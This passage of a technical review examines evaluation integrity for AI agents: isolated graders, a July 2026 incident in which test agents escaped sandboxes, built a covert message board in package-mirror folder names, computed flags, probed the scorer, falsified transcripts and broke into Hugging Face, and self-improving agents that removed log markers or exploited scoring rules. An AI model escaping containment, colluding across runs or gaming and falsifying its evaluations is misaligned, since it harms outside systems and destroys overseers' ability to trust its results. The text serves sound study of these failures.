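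SplitBench distinguishes several ways grading can go wrong. Four concern what the agent can reach: it reads hidden material, alters something that belongs to the grader, slips undeclared files into grading, or causes the score to be taken from a source it controls.

| Protection used alone | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | Removes each of the four problems in 82–95% of affected tasks |
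| Grader's files hidden until grading | Achieves most of the same effect against reading hidden material |
| Agent runs as an ordinary user, without administrator rights | Removes about half of the reading and altering problems |
| Read-only task files | Removes about a third of the altering problems |
| Restricted system calls and privileges | Removes 2% |
| No outside network access | Removes 2% |

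A separate environment was clearly the most effective. Hiding the grader's files is much simpler and prevents most leaks of hidden material, which suggests that these leaks usually came from files the agent could reach. But hiding the files doesn't stop an agent from forging a result or altering the software that the tests use.

Blocking the network had a small estimated effect because most exploits in the sampled benchmarks were local. Jain found that models on SWE-bench Pro retrieved fixes mostly from the web, so blocking access matters much more there. The estimates also assume that an agent would not have found another way to cheat once its original method was blocked, and nobody reran the agents to test this.

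None of the six protections helped when a grader counted a crash as a pass or when the tests did not capture the purpose of the task. SplitBench has a rule that crashes count as failures, but it relies on whoever writes the tests to make them capture the task's purpose.

Zheng and colleagues describe a theorem-proving task in which the grader ran in its own environment and rebuilt the whole project, but the agent's submission switched off a check that the proof software needed to reject invalid proofs. Separating the grader did not help because the harmful setting was part of the submission. A similar trick got past SplitBench on a Terminal-Bench proof task, where the tests checked only that the proof file compiled and contained certain text.

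### What SplitBench cannot grade or prevent

The team could not convert 22 tasks, 14 of which conflicted with SplitBench's design. Three of the 14 required a running process, which is lost because SplitBench copies only files. Four set a speed target, and a time measured in an environment that the agent's code may control is unreliable. The other seven needed special privileges or system locations, or had no fixed place for the agent's work. The remaining eight tasks were excluded for practical reasons, such as size limits or a reference solution that failed its own tests.

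SplitBench lets an agent reach only the sites its task needs and turns off the model provider's web search by default, but it doesn't control what the agent does on a permitted site. The agent could store notes there for a later run, look up a solution, or attack the service, as agents did with a permitted package mirror in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. SplitBench also assumes that agents can't escape its containers, and an escape would defeat all its boundaries.

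SplitBench also can't make published answers secret again. Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE are public, so a model may have learned their tests in training, as happened with SWE-bench. Twelve of the attacks passed using only public answers. Preventing this requires unpublished test inputs.

SplitBench's strictest limit is that it deliberately gives the agent no feedback from the grader. The agent can test its own work before submitting, but it never learns whether it passed, so it can't use the result to improve. This suits a final evaluation but not a system that is supposed to learn from its mistakes.

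*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what agents lose without feedback. It tested four agents on 20 computer hardware design problems. All four matched or exceeded the baseline designs on average when they got repeated feedback from a simulator, but only GPT-5.5 stayed above the baseline without it. Each result comes from a single run, and the restriction was harsher than SplitBench's because the agents couldn't test their designs in a simulator before submitting them.

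A developer training a model with SplitBench would have to give the training program at least the verdict. The expected answers could stay with the Oracle, but the program would reward every pass, including those from weak tests. The model could then learn to exploit the tests in at least 34 of the 180 converted tasks without breaching the boundary.

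## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: a test boundary that failed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

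### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a piece of software and a specific weakness in it. The agent has to turn the weakness into a working attack and, as in Cybench, retrieve a secret flag as proof.

OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents also ran without the products' standing instructions or the second model that reviews risky actions. Instead, OpenAI relied on isolating each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, an internal service that fetched packages from the internet and kept copies.

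The two models in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to the research model.

Many of the tasks may have no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

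### How separate runs became connected

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same copy of Artifactory. An agent could see traces of what others had fetched, and its permission to install packages also let it create folders. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible created a folder whose name was a request for help. Other agents found the folder and replied in the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

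By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. A folder name holds little text, so agents split files into hundreds or thousands of fragments and reassembled them after transfer.

The board turned separate attempts into one continuing project. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, which then assigned work to many others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but that the others could learn from. METR concluded that even a very long-running agent would probably not have achieved some of the results alone.

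Any benchmark score relies on each run being separate evidence about the model. If one agent can post a cheat for all the others, a thousand passes may reflect a single discovery. Noninterference therefore has to hold between runs, so that nothing one agent does changes what another sees, as well as between the agents and the hidden test. Separate sandboxes did not prevent interference between runs, because they shared a service that recorded its users' requests. The sites that SplitBench lets agents reach could become a channel between runs in the same way.

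### Computed answers, a study of the scorer, and a break-in

The agents first found a way to calculate the test's answers without attacking anything. ExploitGym generates each answer, or flag, by applying a formula to the task's details and a seed. OpenAI was using the default seed, and public material showed how the formula worked, so agents could calculate the flag for any task. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they had this universal cheat within four hours. This is a case of acquired contamination, as when agents looked up bug fixes on SWE-bench. A private seed would probably have prevented it.

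The agents then studied the scorer. According to the paper that introduced ExploitGym, a second check tests whether an agent got the flag through the specified weakness. Agents expected a model to read their transcripts and reject a flag they had calculated. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify their transcripts, and tamper with the grading.

An agent normally learns nothing from grading, because its run has ended by then. To get around this, some agents left behind scripts that would send a message to the board when the scorer opened the flag file. One message revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agent that had left the script could no longer use this information, but other agents could. METR found that, by 13 July, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

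OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so a calculated flag would have passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of the further effort improved the agents' scores. Without a second check, the scorer also couldn't distinguish a calculated flag from one obtained by hacking.

Finally, agents entered outside systems. They used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. They used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its production workers (machines that process datasets). They also gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. The agents also misused a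 customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and a user account at a company that OpenAI does not name.

Each of these could have happened without the others. A private seed would have protected the flags but not Hugging Face. Stronger network isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but the scorer would still have accepted a calculated flag.

### The dispute over motive

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation a week later. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show this.

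METR's figures come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. A language model classified the aims in their written reasoning. It labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main aim was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely and considers the two aims hard to separate, because an agent could want a transcript for either purpose.

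The circumstances favour METR's interpretation. Most of the agents already had their flag, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI's August post still gives the search for solutions as a main reason for the attacks, but adds that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the grader.

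If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack. Giving the agents accurate information about the scorer might have, but they would then probably have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

### Warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The technical report gives this sequence:

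| 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other notes in Artifactory during training, and used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed both late in the month |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Staff traced the scan to the test and to a message board, but let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
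| 8–13 July | Set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack, which Hugging Face stopped |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Staff followed up an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The June alarm worked, but the staff who responded did not treat communication between test runs as a reason to stop. In July, the leaders of the response did not know how significant the message board was. They closed the known route to administrator access and kept the service. Agents had internet access and a new message board within two days of the rebuild.

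OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board was in use, so rebuilding Artifactory erased the old messages but not what the model had learned. A later review found that training had rewarded unauthorised communication, and that the more serious forms, such as sharing data, became more common over one training run. A channel that opens during training can therefore affect a later test even after the operator closes it.

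### Evidence that the agents could alter

Once an agent has escaped its sandbox, it may be able to change the record of what it did there. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found falsified entries that showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR could not rule out others that were better hidden.

OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, and neither report explains the difference. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

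The record of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, when agents already had administrator access to the system that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but cannot rule it out.

METR's analysis also depended on one of the models under investigation. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

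Hugging Face's separate investigation provided a check on OpenAI's records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own inquiry. An operator who wants to show that a boundary held needs records like these, which don't depend on the system being tested or on any machine it may have taken over.

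### Limits of a single case

METR's main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so the share that joined the attack, 700 out of 1,200, applies only to agents that had already found it. It is not a general rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, for example, 6% used the board. The agents' decisions were also not independent, because each new participant made the board more useful to the next, so the incident is closer to one case than to 1,200 as evidence of how often such a boundary fails.

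The conditions were also unusual, because the model was exceptionally persistent, many tasks were impossible and safeguards had been reduced. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents running with the software and instructions used in its products compromised outside infrastructure over 100 times less often. METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI, but those reports do not show how common it is.

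The evidence on intent is mixed. Agents often wrote that they were exceeding their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the "target server, not HF infra", so ignorance of the rules does not explain the attack. A few declined to take part or limited what they did. But the agents' remarks don't show that the models had a lasting aim beyond the test. In the cases METR saw, agents that wanted to falsify transcripts were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. METR's agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

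### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut its research sandboxes off from Artifactory, which it later removed from them completely. Within five days, it had stopped all training and use of the research model. The technical report describes further changes as of late August, many of them still under way:

- High-risk tests get no internet access, either directly or through another service. At most they can use a controlled web cache when a particular task requires it.
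- Each high-risk test runs inside a virtual machine, with separate network barriers around the sandbox and around the cluster of computers that hosts it.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services that could offer a way around these barriers.
- Automated monitors read agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

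OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It made this claim after using the incident to improve its monitors, so the claim is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of escape.

The plan in the technical report focuses on containment, monitoring, training and incident response. It does not mention removing impossible tasks from ExploitGym or checking how an agent obtained its flag. Without that check, even an agent in a perfectly sealed sandbox could pass by calculating the flag.

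## Self-improving agents: what feedback the optimiser may see

Unlike an agent in a SplitBench test, a system that is supposed to improve itself has to find out which of its changes worked, so some feedback must cross the boundary. Such systems usually run a loop:

1. A language model proposes a candidate, which can be a program for some task or a new version of the agent itself.
2. An evaluator runs the candidate and scores it.
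3. The system stores the candidate with its score and chooses which stored candidates to build on.
4. The model receives the chosen candidates, often with notes on earlier attempts, and proposes the next one.

The model's weights can stay fixed throughout.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is an early example of a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a score on programming tasks and keeps a growing archive of versions to build on.

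Researchers reported that one variant of a self-improving agent gamed a check for fabricated tool use. Some agents had claimed to run software tests that they never ran, so the researchers began scoring agents on whether they did this. The check relied on markers in the agent's log, and the variant removed the markers instead of solving the problem, so the check detected nothing. The agent could do this because its own code produced the markers and it was free to edit that code. Keeping the check secret would not have protected the markers. To prevent the tampering, software outside the agent's control would have had to record the tool use.

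### EvoTrias: a private evaluator that returns a few numbers

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a system that divides the loop among three parts, which can exchange only specified information.

| Part | What it decides | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Which earlier candidates to build on, and which lessons to pass on | The results of all past attempts |
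| Proposal | How to build the next candidate | The public task contract, plus the candidates and lessons that Governance chose |
| Judgment | Whether a candidate is valid, and how well it scores | The finished candidate |

The public contract states the objective, the constraints, what the metrics mean, the time limits and the budget. The evaluator's code and test cases stay private. For a candidate x, the evaluator J returns

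J(x) = (v, f, m),

where v says whether the candidate is valid, f is the fitness (the single number to maximise) and m is a set of metrics averaged or totalled over the test cases.

These metrics can be informative. In a task on filtering noisy signals, one stored note records that a change cut false reversals from 13.4 to 3.2 while slightly increasing the lag. The next agent can use this to decide what to work on, but it doesn't learn which test signals caused the problems.

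EvoTrias protects the evaluator in three ways. Its prompts forbid agents to read the evaluator's code. Where the benchmark allows it, the evaluator runs as an isolated service. A program outside the agent also checks each tool call and blocks any attempt to open the evaluator's files. In one run, an agent tried to read the evaluator despite the instruction, and the program blocked it. EvoTrias reads scores directly from the evaluator's result file, so agents can't report their own.

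The last protection inspects the agent's requests but not what a candidate program does while the evaluator runs it. If the evaluator isn't in an isolated service, a candidate might be able to open the evaluator's files. Preventing that would take a separation like SplitBench's.

Several earlier systems deliberately show the evaluator's code to the learner. AdaEvolve and EvoX include it in prompts for the models that direct the search. CORAL, whose coding agents both direct the search and write the candidates, hides the answer keys but gives the agents the scoring code. For their main comparison, Ai and colleagues blocked this access in every system. EvoTrias came first or joint first on nine of twelve mathematical and computer systems tasks with each of two language models, so a search can make good progress without access to the evaluator's code.

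Governance also limits what each agent learns about the other attempts. To test this, Ai and colleagues built a version in which the coding agent could read the full history and made the search decisions itself. The evaluator stayed private. On the signal task, the average score over three runs fell from 0.760 to 0.639. The agents soon concentrated on one of the four starting ideas, and 89% of the lessons they wrote down came from attempts that changed the score by less than 2%. This version gave the agent both more information and more decisions, so the experiment doesn't show which change lowered the score.

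### What happened when agents could read the evaluator

Ai and colleagues also used the Signal Processing task to measure the effect of keeping the evaluator private. They tested EvoTrias and two versions of CORAL, one with a single agent and one with four, under two conditions. Agents could not read the evaluator's code in the protected condition, but in the exposed condition they could, and their instructions pointed them to it. Each system ran three times in each condition.

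The task is to write a program that filters noise out of a changing signal. The evaluator's code shows the scoring rule, which combines smoothness, tracking error and other measures, and the five test signals, generated from fixed seeds. Ai and colleagues scored each final program on those five signals and on two sets that the search had not used. One set contained 25 new signals of the same five types. The other contained 20 signals with different kinds of noise, and half of these signals were of new types.

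| System | Evaluator's code | Five test signals | New signals, same types | New types and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

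Exposure raised the score on the five test signals by 0.093 on average. On new signals of the same types, the average gain was 0.052, and all three systems benefited. On the most unfamiliar signals, the average gain was only 0.009, because single-agent CORAL gained 0.066 while four-agent CORAL and EvoTrias each lost 0.020.

The gain shrank in every system as the signals became less familiar, so the agents had probably fitted their programs partly to the test signals. It is less certain that exposure made two of the systems worse. When Ai and colleagues reran the protected version of EvoTrias for their test of Governance, its average on the five test signals was 0.760 instead of 0.733, so two averages of three runs can differ by 0.027 without any change in access to the evaluator.

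One program that CORAL wrote in the exposed condition shows how the fitting worked. It classified each signal as one of the five types, then applied a procedure for that type. The agent noted in a comment that it had tuned these procedures against the evaluator's fixed seeds. The program also copied the last input value to the end of its output, which reduced one error term to zero without filtering anything. It scored 0.809 on the test signals and 0.688 on the most unfamiliar ones. A program that EvoTrias wrote in the protected condition instead estimated the noise from each signal, and scored 0.719 and 0.730 respectively. The two programs come from different systems, so this is not a controlled comparison.

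Copying the last value exploits the scoring rule. All three sets share that rule, so copying also works on new signals, much like the vocabulary trick in Wahi's contract system. Some of the gain that carried over may come from exploiting the rule in this way.

On a second task, Circle Packing, exposure changed the scores by less than 1%. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks the one arrangement the task asks for, so there are no unseen cases on which a good result could fail. In Signal Processing, the five test signals represent all the signals a filter might have to handle, and a program can do well on them without being a good filter.

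The Circle Packing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was little room for exposure to raise the scores. In the main experiment, the three systems averaged between 2.623 and 2.635 with the evaluator protected. The best result any system reached was 2.636, less than half a percent above the lowest of those averages.

In the protected condition, all three systems did about as well on the most unfamiliar signals as on the test signals. Bertran and colleagues similarly found no visible overfitting when research agents received only ordinary scores. But these results from a few searches don't guarantee that others will avoid overfitting, since the bit bound gives no useful limit for a test of five signals.

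A search can also fit its benchmark without anyone trying to exploit it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examines 16 cases in which the winning program's gain did not transfer to held-out tests. One category in its audit is programs with a fault in code that the benchmark's own cases never run. Such a fault never lowers the score, so selection does not favour programs without it.

### Rich feedback on practice tasks, one run of the test

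A development score isn't independent evidence, even when the evaluator's code is private. Ai and colleagues also used EvoTrias to improve OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software, which has about 680,000 lines of code. They report a 13.2% gain on 300 problems, but the search had received scores on those same problems. In a separate experiment, the search used only 60 of the problems, and the gain on those was 16.9%. Running the resulting program on the other 240 would have been a better test.

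*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with this separation built in. A research agent has to improve a second AI system based on a small language model. The agent can change the training data and the training program, and in two of the five tasks it can also change the harness. It has eight graphics processors and either 16 or 24 hours.

During that time, the agent can submit versions of its system for validation. For each, it gets a score and a full record of what the system did on every validation task. This is much more than EvoTrias returns, and it helps the agent find out why its system failed. At the end, the agent chooses one version, and an isolated grader runs it once on separate test tasks. The agent never learns the result.

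Peng and colleagues run the grader in its own container, keep the test data out of the agent's reach, and block the agent's access to outside networks. They introduced these restrictions partly because research agents on an earlier benchmark, PostTrainBench, had trained their models on test data. Of the eight other benchmarks they compare, only three fully isolate the final test.

Six research agents, each built on a different language model, raised a small model's average test score from 22.7% to between 31.0% and 38.3%. A version of the small model tuned by human developers scored 47.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, the GPT-6 Astra agent raised the score from 32.9% to 53.7%, close to the human-tuned model's 55.4%. On a test of command-line work, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's final system scored 8.9%, the same as at the start.

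Peng and colleagues observe that the best validation performance does not consistently carry over to the test questions. Overfitting is one possible reason, but three of the five tasks take their validation and test questions from different benchmarks, so a change might help on one and not the other even without overfitting. The comparison is cleaner for SWE-bench Verified and a test of tool use in conversation, where validation and test questions are separate parts of the same benchmark.

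The final test is only partly secret, because models have memorised some of SWE-bench Verified's public fixes. A research agent could put a remembered fix into the training data without seeing the test during its run.

*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lacked a protected final test. The system revises its own tools, instructions and other software while it works on a task. The agent that proposes a revision also judges whether it is good enough to keep.

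In one project, the agent tested 77 factors (measures that might help predict returns) and 40 versions of a trading strategy. It built reliable software for this research, and rerunning the selected strategy reproduced the original calculation. But the strategy did not show the advantage over its comparison that the task required.

Even a better result would have been hard to interpret, because nothing enforced the separation between the final evaluation data and the development data. As with private variants on Chatbot Arena, the best of 40 equally good strategies would look better than the average by luck. The gap would be about 2.2 standard deviations if the strategies' results were independent. It is smaller here because versions of one strategy resemble each other, but the agent can't measure it with the data it used to choose the strategy.

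In an experiment on SWE-bench Pro, Zhang, Yang and colleagues withheld the final grades while the agent worked. It solved 600 of 731 tasks when it could revise itself and 578 when it could not. The team lacked the results for individual tasks, so it is unclear how many tasks self-revision gained and how many it lost. Gaining 22 tasks and losing none would be strong evidence of improvement, but chance could easily explain gaining 122 and losing 100.

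### Should the evaluator change too?

An evaluator can be private and still stop being useful. In the essay *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. When they ran a long search with a fixed evaluation, the candidates eventually scored about the same, and progress stalled. The problem is worse for work such as research papers, which has no simple test.

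Their answer is the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system developed mainly at the University of Cambridge that improves its evaluators along with its agents. The obvious danger is that the agents' scores rise because the evaluator has become more lenient. To prevent this, the system changes evaluators only at fixed checkpoints:

1. It freezes the current evaluator, for example a model that reviews papers.
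2. Until the next checkpoint, agents produce new versions of themselves, and the frozen evaluator scores their work.
3. At the checkpoint, the system compares the evaluator with rivals that the search has produced. It tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of real examples with known answers, and uses a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy so that a lucky rival is unlikely to win.
4. If a rival wins, the system deletes every score that the old evaluator gave and begins scoring the stored agents again.

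The last step matters because scores from two evaluators are not comparable. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents.

Repeated scoring can add many evaluations, so the gaps between checkpoints grow. Suppose a search makes 1,024 evaluations, and each change of evaluator requires repeating all earlier evaluations. Changing the evaluator after every evaluation would require more than 500,000 repeats. If it can change only at checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 evaluations, there are at most 1,023 repeats.

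The largest gains came in paper writing. Iacob and colleagues had four automated reviewers assess papers from each version of the writing agent. The writer from a search with a fixed evaluator had an average acceptance rate of 21.8%, compared with 38.8% for one from the new system using similar compute. Most of the advantage remains without the one reviewer that came from the new system itself, as the rates are then 25.7% and 42.0%.

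However, the reviewers disagreed widely, accepting between 2% and 81% of the better writer's papers. Without human ratings, it is hard to tell whether the papers improved or only became better suited to automated reviewers. The gains were smaller on mathematical proofs, where graders are harder to fool. The best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-built system, but it wrote fewer proofs that earned full marks.

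An evolving evaluator may help even where good tests exist. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that its system, whose evaluator evolves, outperformed the fixed-evaluator search on both coding benchmarks. The coding agents still had to pass tests, but a learned reviewer provided a second assessment using far fewer resources than running the tests.

The system can also use its agents' successes to correct the evaluator. Iacob and colleagues found that reviewing models accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. At a checkpoint, they rewarded the next reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. A reviewer that rejected everything would do badly on the anchor, so the search had to find one that treated the two kinds of paper more equally.

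The system depends heavily on the anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that holding every evaluator to the same examples limits the evaluation to qualities those examples can measure. The anchor also helps decide which evaluator wins, so the winner's accuracy on it is no longer independent evidence. The system still needs a separate set of examples that the search never uses.

The system in *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a metric for a self-improving agent's work by combining small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw. It searches for a combination that agrees with ten reference examples, and also uses consensus on unlabelled outputs to guide the search. It then audits the metric on a separate anchor set that the search never reads. People can inspect the finished metric because it consists of individual detectors instead of a single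 judge model.

The separate audit is essential with only ten reference examples. Suppose each example has a yes/no answer, and the search tries 1,000 metrics that answer at random. Each metric has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one will match perfectly. That match would be luck, and the same metric would do no better than chance on the audit.

Evolving evaluators are therefore compatible with a separate, fixed test. The evaluator that guides the search can become stricter as agents improve, while the fixed test shows whether later agents are better than earlier ones. The test must be difficult enough to distinguish them, and it stays independent only if nobody uses its results to choose the next agent or evaluator.

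Few studies publish enough to compare development scores with audit scores. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of research on self-improvement, identifies 45 studies that claim gains accumulating over several rounds. Of these, 27 audited their systems at more than one point, six of them with an evaluation that was only partly separate. Only seven reported development and audit scores for the same rounds, which readers need to see when the two start to diverge. Even then, the audit can miss a problem if it has the same blind spots as the development score. According to the review, this can happen with human raters, software tests and judge models from a different family.

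## One model as solver and judge: shared parameters and information flow

Systems that improve themselves often rely on a language model to judge their work, and sometimes the same model does the work and judges it. An obvious worry is that a model will go easy on itself. The obvious remedy is a judge with different weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. But a solver (the model doing the task) can learn from repeated verdicts how to please a judge with different weights, and an operator can withhold the verdicts of a judge with the same weights. There are therefore four arrangements:

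| | Verdicts return to the solver | Verdicts never return |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | The solver can fit the judge. If training also changes the judge, the judge can drift along with the solver. | The solver has nothing to fit, but the judge may miss the errors that the solver makes. |
| Different weights | The solver can still fit the judge. | The solver has nothing to fit, and the judge may catch more of its errors. |

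Suppose an operator uses a frozen copy of the solver as the judge. The copy works in a fresh context, so it reads only the finished answer and the grading criteria, not the text that led to the answer. Neither the solver nor anyone who chooses between versions of it sees the verdicts. If the operator secretly replaced the copy with a stricter judge, the solver would behave exactly as before. This setup meets the condition for noninterference, even though the solver and the copy have identical weights.

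Using a judge with different weights does not provide this protection when the solver learns from the judge's verdicts. The optimiser in Wahi's contract system found its vocabulary trick by trial and error, and the same search would work on any judge with the same preference, whatever its weights.

### RecurSE: a judge that learns from its own copy

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, trained language models to judge other models' answers, with no human labels in the reward. Their system, RecurSE, repeats three steps:

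1. The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning, and writes yes or no for each criterion. It makes eight attempts.
2. A checker reads each attempt and scores the reasoning against a second list of criteria, which describe good judging.
3. The training program makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable, then copies the judge's new weights into the checker.

The judge is therefore the learner here, and the checker is its evaluator. In a version that failed, the checker also answered yes or no to each of its criteria, and the reward was the share of yes answers. Liu and colleagues compared it with a version in which the checker gives one overall score from 0 to 4. The table shows the changes between training steps 10 and 100:

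| Checker's format | Share of yes verdicts | Reward (0 to 1) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 73.0% → 79.1% | 0.465 → 0.698 | 72.9% → 73.0% |
| Score from 0 to 4 | 70.7% → 69.5% | 0.484 → 0.656 | 72.4% → 78.7% |

With the yes/no format, the reward rose by half while the judge got no better. Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting the checker's score S into parts:

S = aU + bB + ε.

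U is the true quality of the reasoning, B is a bias towards the word "yes", and ε is noise. The coefficients a and b determine how strongly U and B affect the score. Because the judge and the checker share weights, an update that makes "yes" more likely in the judge's verdicts also makes it more likely in the checker's.

Whether training favours the better attempt can depend on the size of b. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.3. An attempt with quality 0.6 and bias 0.2 scores 0.66, while a worse attempt with quality 0.5 and bias 0.8 scores 0.74, so training favours the worse one. If b is 0.1 instead, the scores are 0.62 and 0.58, and training favours the better one.

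Training compares the eight attempts with one another, so a bonus that all of them receive cancels out. If the checker becomes more likely to approve everything, the reward curve rises, but that part of the rise doesn't train the judge. The harm occurs when attempts with more yes verdicts score higher than the others.

The repair changes the interface but leaves the weights shared. The checker still reads the judge's full reasoning, but a habit of writing "yes" no longer directly raises the score. Liu and colleagues claim that this makes b much smaller, but they don't claim that it removes every shortcut.

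The comparison is good evidence that the format matters, but weaker evidence that sharing caused the inflation, because both versions shared weights. A separate checker with a yes/no format might also have favoured judges that output "yes".

### Replacing the checker with another model

Liu and colleagues also kept the improved format and changed the checker's weights. The learner was a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, with 9 billion parameters. One alternative checker was a frozen copy of the untrained learner, and another was a separate Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Each cell gives the result at the run's peak and at the end of training:

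| Test | No training | Same weights, updated | Frozen copy | Separate larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% → 75.9% | 62.7% → 61.3% | 73.1% → 72.4% |
| HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% → 82.9% | 85.0% → 76.0% | 79.8% → 79.7% |
| RubricBench | 76.0% | 79.1% → 77.8% | 76.5% → 77.8% | 79.9% → 79.4% |
| CheckEval | 0.422 | 0.441 → 0.345 | 0.442 → 0.454 | 0.471 → 0.459 |

HealthBench measures agreement with physicians about medical answers, RubricBench measures how often the judge picks the better of two answers, and CheckEval measures correlation with human ratings of summaries. The hard criteria and the accuracy figures in the format comparison come from the same set, but their starting values differ, so only changes within each table are comparable.

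All three checkers sent their scores back to the learner, and each run ended below the untrained judge on at least one test. With the separate model, accuracy on HealthBench was almost three points below the starting level even at the peak. With the frozen copy, it was above that level at the peak but 6.5 points below it at the end. One would expect this if the judge gradually fitted the checker's faults, but the scores alone don't establish the cause.

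Liu and colleagues conclude that a checker must improve along with the judge. Their table supports this for the hard criteria and HealthBench, but the separate model gave the best results on RubricBench and CheckEval. That model was also three times the learner's size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of different weights.

To decide when to stop training the shared version, they use 100 prompts with human-checked labels and calculate

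V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3.

A is the judge's accuracy, and e is the average error in the checker's score as a fraction of the 0–4 scale. The error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, each of which may be off by e. V peaked at step 130 of 200, when the checker's scores were most accurate. The judge's accuracy on the hard criteria kept rising after that, so using it alone to decide when to stop would have led to training for too long.

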